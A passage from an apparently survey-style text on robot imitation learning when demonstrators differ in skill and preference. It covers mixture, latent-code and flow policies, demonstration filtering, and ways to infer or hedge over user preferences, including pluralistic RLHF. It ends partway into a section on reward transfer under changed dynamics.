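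In one of Mandlekar and colleagues' datasets, a single operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once putting a can in the bin and once deliberately tossing it outside. The dataset labels the tosses as failures, but if the operator had wanted the can on the floor, the recordings would be the same and the difference would be one of preference. Behaviour cloning on this data put the can in the bin in 64% of runs, or 70% when the policy had a memory of earlier steps. A perfect copy of the mixture would score 50%, and part of the excess probably comes from reporting each policy's best result during training. Telling an algorithm which outcome people wanted, through a reward for the successful runs, did not reliably help in 2021. Two reinforcement learning algorithms that received the reward did worse than behaviour cloning, at 45% and 6%, while the best algorithm with access to it reached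 75%.

### Methods that keep behaviours apart

The oldest remedy changes only the policy's output. Instead of the centre of one bell curve, the network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each,

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(o)\; \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_k(o),\, \sigma_k^2(o)\big),$$

and training minimises the usual log loss. With $K = 2$, the best fit in the corridor has centres at −1 and +1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With $K = 1$ and a fixed width, it is the squared-error policy again. A mixture output can therefore recover distinct actions at a given moment and how common each is. The developer has to choose $K$, which is awkward when nobody knows how many ways of doing the task the data contains. Nothing ties the "left" curve at one step to the "left" curve at the next, either, and nothing links a curve to a person.

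A latent intention variable deals with consistency over a run. It is an extra input $c$, which the algorithm draws at random at the start of a run and then holds fixed, so that the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, add such a code to GAIL, whose discriminator is $D$ in the objective below. By itself the extra input achieves nothing, because the policy can ignore it. InfoGAIL therefore trains another network, $Q$, to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and rewards the policy when the guess is right:

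$$\min_{\pi,\,Q}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log Q(c \mid s,a)] - \lambda_2 H(\pi) .$$

The first two terms make the policy's behaviour resemble the demonstrators' combined behaviour. The third makes different codes produce recognisably different behaviour, and the last keeps the actions varied.

Li and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 80 demonstrations of overtaking, some on the left and some on the right, and a code with two values. After training, one value produced overtaking on the left and the other on the right, with a few exceptions. $Q$ classified 81.9% of the demonstrators' state-action pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for simple clustering and 90.8% for an image classifier. Plain GAIL mixed the two manoeuvres, passing the other car on the right and then swinging suddenly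 to the left. Its discriminator checks one state-action pair at a time, so it can accept a run that combines pieces of both manoeuvres.

*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar et al., 2017) reaches nearly the same objective from a different starting point. The policy's actions should be varied when the intention $i$ is unknown and predictable once it is fixed, so the method maximises $H(\pi(a \mid s)) - H(\pi(a \mid s, i))$. The derivation again leads to a reward for behaviour from which a network can predict the intention. In simulation, the training data mixed demonstrations of a two-legged figure running forwards, running backwards and jumping, shuffled so that no demonstration stayed intact. The policy learned all three behaviours, one for each value of $i$, while the version without the extra reward only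 learned to jump.

Hausman and colleagues' experiments also show the limits of latent codes. When an arm had to reach towards four targets, a code with four discrete values found all four, but a continuous code, which doesn't require the developer to choose the number of values, found only two. When every demonstration reached a single target in the same way, a code with two values still produced two different paths. The objective rewards differences between codes whether or not the demonstrators differed, so finding two behaviours doesn't prove that there were two preferences. The demonstrators were all simulated too, and each was an expert at its own task, so differences in skill could not have confounded the result.

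Li and colleagues describe the hidden factors in real people's demonstrations as including both expertise and preferred strategy. InfoGAIL's objective has no term that distinguishes them, so one value of the code may come to represent overtaking on the left and another braking late. InfoGAIL also requires the developer to know how common each value is. If the developer assumes an even split in the corridor, any two values whose shares of left passes average 60% match the data. Even in the most distinct such pair, one value always produces a left pass and the other does so in 20% of its runs, so the second value still mixes the two preferences.

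The code's values also have no labels, so somebody has to run the policy and watch it before they can say that the first value means "left". *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that InfoGAIL draws its code at random, so a simulated car may drive in a style unlike that of the driver it is supposed to represent. A successor called Burn-InfoGAIL infers the code from that driver's own driving just before the policy takes over. A household robot could likewise watch its owner stack three mugs and pick the matching code, as long as some demonstrator had stacked them that way.

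Diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies use neither a fixed number of bell curves nor a code. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the objective for a flow policy. Take a demonstrated action $a$ and a random number $z$ from a standard bell curve, and blend them as $I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network $b$ sees the blend and the observation, and learns the direction from the noise to the action:

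$$\min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| b(I_t, t, o) - (a - z) \big\|^2 .$$

To act, the policy draws a fresh $z$ and follows the predicted direction in small steps until $t = 1$.

This is squared error again, but the policy need not output the average action. At $t = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and the best guess for the action is −0.2, as before. Suppose the blend is −0.5 halfway along. It could have come from the action −1 with $z = 0$ or from +1 with $z = -2$, and the first is about eleven times as likely, so the best guess is now −0.83. Each step makes the guess more definite, and the policy ends at −1 or +1 in roughly the same proportions as in the demonstrations. In principle a flow policy can represent any number of distinct behaviours without anyone specifying the number in advance. But users can't choose which behaviour it produces, because that depends on $z$, which the policy draws anew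 for each chunk of actions and which has no fixed meaning from one image to the next.

### What extra operators did to the policy

Robomimic, a test suite by Mandlekar and colleagues, gave an early measurement of how much pooling data from different demonstrators lowers performance. Each single-expert set has 200 demonstrations, and each multi-human set has 300, with 50 from each of two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. On the square-nut task, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 78.7% of runs when trained on the single expert's data and in 52.7% when trained on the larger mixed set. Adding memory raised these scores to 84.0% and 78.0%.

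Most of that loss may be due to skill. Plain cloning scored 58.7% with 100 demonstrations from only the two experienced operators, and 22.0% with 100 from only the two inexperienced ones. Combining the two sets gave 46.7%, so adding the inexperienced operators' data lowered the score. Adding the same data raised the success of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%, possibly because a few seconds of past movement show whose style the robot is following, which a single image doesn't. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the lower scores on mixed data to both poor and conflicting demonstrations. Everyone was trying to put the nut on the peg, so the data can't show what happens when people disagree about the result.

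Gandhi and colleagues came closer to isolating style. They trained a policy on 50 of the single expert's demonstrations of the nut task, which gave 38.7% success, and then added 50 more from one operator at a time. Adding 50 from the same expert raised success to 54.3%, while adding 50 from the other experienced operator raised it only to 40.3%. Demonstrations from the two adequate operators lowered it to 37.3% and 27.3%. The two experienced operators have the same skill grade, so the 14-point gap between their results is probably due largely to style, though two people with the same grade needn't be equally good.

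A mixture output did not prevent the drop in performance. With two bell curves, one for each operator, the policy scored 23.3% on the expert's demonstrations alone and 10.0% after the least compatible operator's were added. This is a poor test of mixture outputs, because the policy was already weak on the expert's demonstrations. A policy with memory, trained on squared error, did about as badly. Yet in Mandlekar and colleagues' study, replacing the mixture output of a policy with memory by a single prediction cut success by 58%, in relative terms, on the multi-human version of a two-armed task. Perhaps a policy needs both memory, to identify which behaviour is under way, and a mixture, to represent more than one. This is a guess, since the two studies also differ in the amount of data.

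In Gandhi and colleagues' best-known experiment, a real robot arm slid a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. A policy trained on fifteen demonstrations by one proficient operator, who always tilted the pan forwards, succeeded 60% of the time. Four newcomers then each added five demonstrations without guidance, and average success fell to 30%. One of them tilted the pan sideways, and the retrained policy moved sideways and forwards before failing, much like the robot in the corridor. After a short round of feedback, the same four people each recorded five new demonstrations, and the policies trained with these succeeded 85% of the time.

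The feedback relies on a compatibility score for each new state-action pair,

$$M = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\!\big((\hat a - a)^2/\lambda,\; 1\big) & \text{if the state is familiar,} \\ 1 & \text{if it is new,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat a$ is what the existing policy would have done, $a$ is what the newcomer did, and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. A state counts as familiar if five separately trained networks roughly agree on the action. The score thus penalises people for departing from the first operator's way only where the policy already has a way. Newcomers watched five runs of the original style, saw a green or red light as they moved the arm, and had to repeat any demonstration in which more than 5% of the steps scored zero. They also saw the worst stretches next to a matching piece of the original operator's work.

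The jump from 30% to 85% probably overstates the effect of guidance. There were only four users, and they always did the unguided round first, so they had more practice by the guided one. Gandhi and colleagues ran a better-designed test on a simulated task with a round nut, randomly assigning sixteen people to guided or unguided recording. The original policy scored 13.3%. Adding unguided demonstrations lowered the score to 9.6%, while adding guided ones raised it to 15.7%, a much smaller gain than in the four-user study.

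The feedback teaches everyone to act like the first operator. This does no harm when the difference is only a habit, since the newcomers didn't care how they tilted the pan, but when it is a preference, whoever came first decides for everybody. Someone who pours the milk first would get red lights until they stopped. Gandhi and colleagues say that their method falls short when users have specific, conflicting preferences.

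### Filtering by learned quality

*Learning to Discern* is a method for selecting good demonstrations from a finished set. Kuhar and colleagues label a small number of demonstrations as good, okay or bad, and cut every demonstration, labelled or not, into short segments. One network learns similar representations for segments of similar quality, taking into account how far into the demonstration they occur. A second learns to give higher scores to segments from better demonstrations. The method then scores every segment of each unlabelled demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the largest share of good segments.

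Kuhar and colleagues used the multi-human nut demonstrations, half with labels and half without. When the same six operators appeared in both halves, the policy succeeded 44% of the time after adding randomly picked runs and 66% after adding runs picked by their filter, the same as with a perfect choice. In a harder test with different operators in each half, random selection gave 20%, their filter 44% and a perfect choice 46%. A filter based on Gandhi and colleagues' approach reached 38%. Of the 50 runs that Kuhar and colleagues' filter kept, 39 came from the good group, so it had learned something about quality that carried over to people it had no labels for. On a real robot stacking cubes, success rose from 50% to 80%, though over only ten trials.

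These results date from 2023 and earlier and concern small policies, but a quality filter reproduces the labeller's judgement whatever the policy's size. If the labeller thinks upright mugs collect dust, they will label demonstrations that leave mugs upright as "bad", and the filter will remove a different preference as if it were poor skill. Robomimic's labels avoid this problem because all six operators wanted the nut on the peg.

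### Do generative policies win because they separate behaviours?

When diffusion policies began to outperform older ones around 2023, the usual explanation was that human demonstrations contain several ways of doing things. Squared-error regression averages them, while a generative policy avoids this by sampling its action from a learned distribution. Pan and colleagues dispute this explanation. They argue that earlier comparisons had given the generative policies better networks, so they trained regression policies and flow policies, which are generative, with the same networks on 28 common benchmarks. Flow was ahead by more than 5% on only a handful, mostly tasks that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another. On LIBERO's household tasks, fine-tuning the vision-language-action model π0 gave success rates of 95.0% with flow and 94.6% with squared error on the tasks that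 vary the goal, and 81.6% and 78.0% on the longest tasks.

They give three further pieces of evidence. First, they drew many actions from a flow policy in deliberately ambiguous situations, such as a T-shaped block that the robot can push round from either side, and the actions formed one cluster instead of two. Second, they replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the policy had learned two distinct behaviours, success should have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 97% to 95% on the T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. Third, they recorded a new dataset from a policy with its randomness switched off, so that each situation had only one action, and flow still beat regression by 72% to 64%.

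The third is the weakest of these. On the original human data the scores were 78% and 58%, so removing the variation cut flow's lead from 20 points to 8. Pan and colleagues call this a slight narrowing, but the lead fell by more than half. The new data came from a neural network and may be easier to fit for other reasons, so the 12-point drop doesn't measure how much the variation mattered. It is still consistent with the usual explanation being partly right.

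Pan and colleagues depart from the usual explanation and attribute the success of flow policies to computing an action in several steps, each with its own training target, and adding noise during training. To test this, they built a policy with just two steps and no randomness in use. It predicts an action from the observation, then predicts again with 0.9 times the first prediction as an additional input. During training, the second step instead receives a slightly noisy version of the demonstrated action. This policy roughly matched flow across the benchmarks, scoring 82.2% on LIBERO's long tasks. When the robot had strayed from the demonstrated path, both policies kept their actions closer to what demonstrators did nearby, but Pan and colleagues have no explanation for this.

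The two-step policy would also avoid the box in theory. Its first prediction is −0.2, and the second step receives −0.18, which is closer to the training inputs paired with −1 than to those paired with +1. The best second prediction is almost exactly −1, so the robot would go left every time. A real network might do something else, since −0.18 is far from anything in its training data. A policy can therefore avoid the average without learning the distribution, but one that does so in this way never reproduces the minority's choice.

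This doesn't contradict the corridor example. Pan and colleagues agree that regression averages the actions when the data contains two different ones for the same observation. But they argue that this seldom happens in the benchmarks, because each observation has so many dimensions that a few hundred demonstrations rarely contain two nearly identical observations. They mostly studied single tasks, and leave open how far the finding extends to many tasks or to large-scale pretraining, where near-identical observations may be more common.

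These newer methods still perform worse when trained on several operators' pooled demonstrations. On Robomimic's two-armed task, Pan and colleagues' flow policy reached 80% at best on the single expert's demonstrations and 52% on those of the six operators. Their two-step policy reached 80% and 62%. The flow policy should have done better than the two-step policy on the mixed data if the main difficulty were failing to represent several behaviours.

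Their results on a simulated kitchen matter most for preferences. The demonstrators there completed the subtasks in various orders, and over 1,000 runs the regression policy, which has no randomness, varied the order about as much as the flow policy did. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the regression policy having learned to switch between orders in response to small differences in what it observed. A dishwasher robot trained in the same way might stand mugs upright when they start near the sink and upside down when they start near the stove, only because an operator who prefers each arrangement happened to record there. A benchmark that accepts either arrangement would count every run as a success, even though an owner who wants one arrangement would sometimes get the other because of where the mugs started.

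## Whose preferences the policy should follow in use

Even when training has kept several ways of handling mugs distinct, someone still has to decide which one the robot should use for the current user. Suppose 70% of the demonstrators handle objects fast and 30% gently, the eventual users divide in the same proportions, and the current user wants gentle handling but hasn't said so. The developers could aim for any of four targets.

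### Four targets

*Reproducing the mix* means using each behaviour as often as the demonstrators did. A generative policy that fits its data well does roughly this by default. The present user gets gentle handling in 30% of runs, and across all users the robot does what the person wants in 58% of runs ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). This target is right when variety is useful in itself. A traffic simulator needs both timid and aggressive drivers, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that sampling from several learned rewards stops a language model from repeating a few high-scoring answers, which helps in creative work. Reproducing the mix is wrong for a person who uses the same robot every day and cares what it does, because it leaves to chance whether she gets the behaviour she wants.

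*Following the majority* means always handling objects fast. If the robot knows nothing about the user and all mistakes are equally bad, no other rule satisfies more people. But the current user never gets what she wants, however long she owns the robot.

*Inferring the user's preference* means starting from the demonstrators' 30% and updating that figure based on what the user does. This can serve users with minority preferences as well as those with majority preferences, if they give cues and the robot interprets those cues correctly.

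*Hedging* means choosing an action that no plausible user would find very bad. It works best when such an action has little downside, such as a detour around a rug whose owner may care about dirt or about slipping. It fails when no compromise between the alternatives is acceptable. If a delivery robot can pass a box on the left or the right, averaging the two sends it into the box. Similarly, pouring half the milk before the cereal suits neither users who want it poured first nor those who want it poured after.

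### Updating on cues

Suppose the user sets a glass down with both hands, and that people who prefer gentle handling are four times as likely to do this as people who prefer speed. By Bayes' rule, each such cue multiplies the odds by four, so after $k$ cues

$$\frac{P(\text{gentle})}{P(\text{fast})} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 4^k .$$

After one cue, the odds that gentle handling is preferred are 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63. After two, they are 48 to 7, or 0.87. A policy that acts on the more probable preference switches to gentle handling after the first cue.

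Some cues mislead, however. Suppose users who want gentle handling give a gentle cue 80% of the time and a hasty one otherwise, and users who want speed do the reverse. After one cue, the policy is right for 80% of each group. After two, it is right for 96% of the users who want speed but only 64% of those who want gentle handling. Conflicting cues cancel out, so the policy returns to its initial 30% probability that the user wants gentle handling and follows the majority preference for speed. The overall share of satisfied users still rises to 86%.

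| Target | How often the present user gets gentle handling | How often users in general get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the mix | 30% | 58% |
| Follow the majority | 0% | 70% |
| Infer, after one cue | 80% | 80% |
| Infer, after two cues | 64% | 86% |
| Hedge by always being gentle | 100% | 30% |

The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent. If the user put down two glasses slowly because her hands were wet, the second glass adds almost no evidence and 0.87 is far too high. Developers have to estimate the factor of four from data that link cues to preferences, which they may not have. If no demonstrator shared the user's preference, its probability starts at zero and no number of cues can raise it.

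Robots have learned about users from several kinds of evidence. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier assistive systems that learned a driving style from choices between pairs of routes, adapted help with dressing to how far a person could move their arms, and learned a person's preferred order of steps by watching them do their share of making a pizza. Other systems asked clarifying questions, which is a form of abstention.

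### Learning several rewards from rankings

Inference needs a list of candidate preferences, and demonstrations are not always the best source. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) argues that people often demonstrate badly because robots have many joints and are hard to steer remotely, but that they can compare two finished runs more reliably. However, each comparison gives little information, and anonymous comparisons can hide disagreement between people. If 70% of answers favour the fast run over the gentle one, the respondents may form two groups with firm opinions, or they may all mildly prefer speed and answer inconsistently.

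Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, therefore ask people to rank several runs at once. People who want speed will tend to put all the fast runs near the top and people who want care all the gentle ones, so the two groups produce different rankings, which a single undecided population would not. Their model assumes $M$ reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_M$, where a share $\alpha_m$ of the answers comes from $R_m$. The probability of a ranking that places run $\xi_1$ first, $\xi_2$ second and so on down to $\xi_K$ is

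$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(\xi_j)}} .$$

A respondent picks a favourite run, with better runs more likely to be picked, then picks a favourite from the rest, and continues until none are left. The algorithm looks for the rewards and shares that make the observed rankings most probable. A theorem guarantees that enough rankings of six runs can almost always identify two reward functions, and rankings of eight runs can identify six.

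Myers and colleagues first simulated 100 pairs of respondents with different rewards. Over 15 rankings, the error of a model with two rewards fell, while that of a model with one reward did not. They then had 26 people, in 13 pairs, rank videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf was full of fruit, the top one held cooked meals and the bottom one toys, so there was no correct answer. Another 24 people ranked landings in a simple spacecraft game. For each ranking, the researchers randomly told them to value either a soft landing or a long flight. When the algorithm chose the most informative runs to show people instead of random ones, it needed about 35% fewer rankings in the game and about 10% fewer with the robot. Both studies measured how well the model predicted ten further rankings, so they don't show whether the robot would put the banana on the shelf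 a person wanted.

The developer has to know the number of rewards in advance or try several numbers. The rewards also need not correspond to individual people. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry, so sorting data by person can mix two preferences. Similarly, a robot that inferred last month that its owner wants gentle handling may be wrong on a morning when she is late for work.

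### Corrections and personalised robots

A correction during use is much stronger evidence of a user's preference than the way they hold a glass. If users who want gentle handling are fifty times as likely as the others to say "more gently", one such remark raises the probability that the user wants gentle handling from 0.30 to 0.96. But gentleness is a matter of degree, and a policy with only "fast" and "gentle" modes will switch from one to the other when the user wanted something in between.

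*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy an extra input, a single number $z$ for style. During training, a network takes in a whole demonstration and assigns it a value of $z$, and the policy learns by behaviour cloning to predict the actions from the state and $z$. Another loss makes the distance between two demonstrations' $z$ values proportional to how differently the robot moved in them, so a value halfway along the scale should produce motion roughly halfway between the extremes. The developers label only the extremes in words, such as "firm" and "gentle". In use, a language model turns the user's request into a new $z$, moving it by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more".

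Robledo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm wiping a table and a real arm folding a T-shirt together with a person. It came closer to the requested pressure or tightness than policies that took the words directly as input, unless those policies had labels for every style in the training data. Those policies did worst when only the two extremes were labelled. Robledo and colleagues also started from the tightest fold and repeated "a bit more loosely than before" five times. With their method, the robot loosened the fold each time, while the policies that took words as input soon settled on one tightness.

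No real users took part in the evaluation. A second language model with extra information about the task wrote the requests, and real people are vaguer. The scale also covers only one preference at a time, so it can't express "firmly but slowly". Physical corrections, such as pushing the arm away from a vase, can convey several preferences at once, but Robledo and colleagues note that these corrections often take effort and expertise.

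### Hedging between plausible rewards

Before the user has given any cue, the robot has to rely on the proportions of preferences among the demonstrators, and the harm from a wrong guess matters as well as its probability. Suppose 70% of users want fast handling and 30% want gentle handling, matching the demonstrators. Fast handling is worth 10 to a user who wants it and −6 to one who wants gentle handling, because it sometimes breaks a glass. Gentle handling is worth 10 to a user who wants it and 2 to one in a hurry. Fast handling has the higher average value, 5.2 compared with 4.4, although the harm to the minority is large.

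Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give an objective that takes both the average and the bad cases into account. Their method, PG-BROIL, starts from a set of reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, each with a probability, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[v(\pi, R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[v(\pi, R)\big],$$

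where $v(\pi, R)$ is the policy's average return if $R$ is the true reward. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the mean of $v$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it covers the worst tenth, which is −6 for fast handling and 2 for gentle handling. Gentle handling then wins unless $\lambda$ exceeds 0.91. The caution fades as evidence arrives. After two hasty cues the probability that the user wants gentle handling is below 3%, the worst tenth for fast handling averages 5.8, and the robot speeds up whatever the value of $\lambda$.

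PG-BROIL trains the policy by scoring each practice run under every candidate reward, then giving extra weight in the next update to the rewards under which the policy currently does worst. It needs no more practice runs than ordinary reinforcement learning because the same run can be scored under every reward.

In Javed and colleagues' main test, a simulated robot was meant to pick up rubbish in a white area and keep out of its grey border. One of the researchers recorded three pairs of demonstrations and judged which in each pair was better. Those judgements were also consistent with rewards for just being in the white area. A policy that maximised the average of the candidate rewards collected 1.6 pieces per run, and behaviour cloning, the best of the five alternatives, collected 3.4. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 and almost never entered the grey border. Some of its candidate rewards penalised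 being in the white area, so loitering there was risky, while picking up rubbish scored well under nearly all of them.

In another test, an arm had to reach a target past a zone that no demonstration had entered. The candidate rewards disagreed about whether the zone was good or bad, and their average happened to be positive. The policy that maximised the average spent 13.5 steps per run in the zone, compared with 1.7 for PG-BROIL, which reached the target at least as well. In an Atari boxing game, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more punches than it took, while no alternative had a margin above 1.7.

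For the rubbish and boxing tests, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of $\lambda$, so the margins are probably somewhat too large. A developer would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing the true reward. Setting it to zero, which ignores the average, is risky. In a navigation task, doing so made training unstable, and the resulting policy was worse on average and in the bad cases than one with $\lambda = 0.2$. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), which introduced the objective for simpler problems, also reports better overall performance than methods that consider only the worst reward or only the average.

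The candidate rewards in all these experiments describe what one demonstrator might have meant. Using the shares of a population as the probabilities, as in the glass-handling example, is a natural extension that the experiments don't test. $\lambda$ would then set how much the majority should give up to protect the people whom the policy serves worst, rather than how cautious to be about misunderstanding one demonstrator.

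### Language models and annotators who disagree

Developers of chatbots face the same choice on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most such methods assume that one reward function produced all the comparisons, and so treat disagreement between annotators as noise.

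If 70% of annotators prefer a brisk answer and 30% a gentle one, the usual reward model scores the brisk answer higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. That small gap represents the split correctly, but a language model that maximises the score gives the brisk answer every time. Pooling the comparisons and then maximising the reward therefore follows the majority, at least between two options. Developers usually soften this effect with a penalty for straying from the original model. Such disagreement also occurs in practice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries whose preferences were subjective and depended on context. It also cites earlier work showing that majority voting among annotators can under-represent some social groups.

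Recent proposals aim at other targets. To reproduce the mix of annotators' preferences, developers can cluster the annotators, fit a reward model to each cluster, and sample from the clusters. They can also personalise the policy to each user. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives annotator $n$ the reward $\sum_k w_{nk} V_k$, a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions $V_k$, so a new user requires only a few weights instead of a whole model. If $V_1$ scored briskness and $V_2$ gentleness, a few comparisons from the user would show how they trade one against the other.

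The annotators have to differ for this to work. If they all weighed briskness and gentleness in the same proportion, their answers would reveal only the combined score. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when data from many users is enough to identify the parts of the shared reward that affect decisions. Many of these methods also require a record of which annotator gave which answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) contrasts them with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. A developer can tell from a wide range that people disagree, but not what any particular user wants.

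Evidence that personalisation changes a policy's behaviour in use is still limited. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that a prominent method, Variational Preference Learning, adapted a policy to individual preferences only in simulated control tasks. The method's language experiments tested whether the reward model predicted users' preferences, not whether a chatbot then gave them better answers.

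### Preferences and irrationality

Inferring preferences from behaviour has a deeper problem that more data cannot solve, because different preferences can explain the same behaviour. A man who smokes every day may do so because he enjoys it, or because he is addicted and wishes he didn't. Turning down a treatment that was certain to work would not prove that he wants to smoke, since he might be in denial about the risks or expect to relapse. Both explanations can predict everything he does, but a helpful robot would bring him cigarettes only if the first were true.

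Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward fits any observed behaviour, because some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, for example one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. They also cite a result that an agent with no information about the reward risks at least half of the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

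Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simpler explanations doesn't help to find the right one. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be: the smoker wants nothing and acts by reflex, he wants exactly whatever he does at each moment, or he wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. They argue, without a full proof, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

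Inferring preferences may still be possible. People judge each other's wishes and lapses all the time and often agree, so, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A developer can build in such assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try three: people plan in the same way across similar tasks, they do reasonably well at getting what they want, and for some tasks the observer already knows what they want. The first assumption needs to be combined with one of the other two, because a person could plan consistently and still always do the opposite of what they want.

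In the experiments, which used simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds, learning the demonstrator's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the method needed a neural network to imitate planning, and the network's inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

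The theorem still applies if we ask the smoker what he wants, because his answer is behaviour too, and a sufficiently strange planner could make him say the reverse of what he wants. But it is easy to accept that people usually mean what they say, and assuming so settles far more cases than watching them does. For household tasks, it is also fairly safe to assume that people act roughly in their own interest. The user who sets glasses down with both hands probably wants them intact, but she may have mistaken plastic cups for glass, in which case copying her care would waste her time. Assuming that people act in their own interest is least safe for addiction, procrastination and other habits they regret, where a policy that treats what they do as what they want can make things worse.

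### Which differences matter

The policy cannot serve everyone's exact preference, and it does not need to. The relevant measure is how much each plausible user loses if the robot takes a given action instead of the one that is best for them. If that loss is very small for every plausible user, the policy can take the action and ignore the differences between users. It can ignore differences in habit this way, and also some real preferences, such as a mild wish that the robot would cross the rug.

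If every available action causes a large loss for some user, the policy must respond to differences in users' preferences. In the glass-handling example, gentle handling causes a loss of 8 for the user in a hurry and fast handling causes a loss of 16 for the other user, so neither behaviour suits both. The same problem arises when one owner wants mugs upside down and another wants them upright. Until the robot has evidence about its user, it should choose the action with the smaller worst-case loss, which is gentle handling in the glass example. Developers have to give it a way to learn what the user prefers, such as an instruction, a correction or a remembered choice.

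The people affected should decide how much loss counts as "very little", and none of the experiments above involved asking real users how much a wrong guess bothered them. Ten wasted seconds are trivial once but add up to an hour a year if they happen every day. The loss may also fall on somebody other than the user. A user who likes speed can have the robot handle her own glasses quickly, but her preference does not settle how it should handle a neighbour's vase.

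## What can be carried over when actions have different effects

A household robot may fail even though its owner's wishes haven't changed, because its commands now have different effects. For example, a repair shop may have fitted a stronger motor, or the developers may want to reuse recordings from an old arm on a new one with fewer joints. The demonstrations remain useful in both cases, but the policy can't just repeat the actions in them.

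Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ during the demonstrations, and let $Q(s' \mid s,a)$ be the same probability when the learned policy is used. A dynamics change means $P$ and $Q$ differ while the goal stays the same. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) uses the same definition, with one reward function for both environments. The classical guarantees for imitation learning assume that $Q = P$, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls these guarantees vacuous under even modest changes.

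### Actions, paths and goals

Suppose a command of 10 moves the gripper 10 cm during the demonstrations, and the mug is 10 cm away. In deployment, a new motor has triple the gain, so the same command moves the gripper 30 cm.

If the policy copies the demonstrator's action, the gripper ends up 20 cm past the mug. If it copies the path, it has to produce the same 10 cm movement. That now takes a command of 3.3, which the policy can compute only if it is given the new gain. If a joint limit stops the gripper after 6 cm, no command reproduces the path. The policy can then carry over only the goal, for example by reaching the mug from the other side.

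| What the policy carries over | When this works | What it needs to know about $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's actions | Commands have nearly the same effect as before | Nothing |
| The path of states | The robot can still follow the path, and it is still a good one | Which command produces each step |
| The inferred reward | The reward describes the goal without the old dynamics mixed in | Enough to find a new way to the goal, usually through practice |

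Copying actions fails less abruptly if the policy gets a new observation after every step. If it has learned to command the remaining distance, a gain of $g$ multiplies that distance by $1-g$ at each step. Starting 10 cm from the target with $g = 1.5$, the gripper goes 5 cm too far, comes back to 2.5 cm short, and soon arrives. With $g = 3$, it goes 20 cm too far, then ends up 40 cm short, then 80 cm too far. This policy works for any gain below 2 and fails above it, so a good score under mild changes, such as those in MAGICAL, doesn't predict performance under larger ones.

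### When an inferred reward transfers

The reward is the only one of these that still applies when the path is blocked, but many different rewards explain the same demonstrations. One well-understood source of this ambiguity is reward shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the true reward $r$ with

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a run, the $\Phi$ added at each step cancels the $\Phi$ subtracted at the next. Only the value at the starting state remains, and no policy can change that, so the best policy is the same for $\hat r$ as for $r$.

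Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shaping can nevertheless mislead a policy once the dynamics change:

1. Demonstrations under $P$ can't distinguish the true reward from a shaped one.
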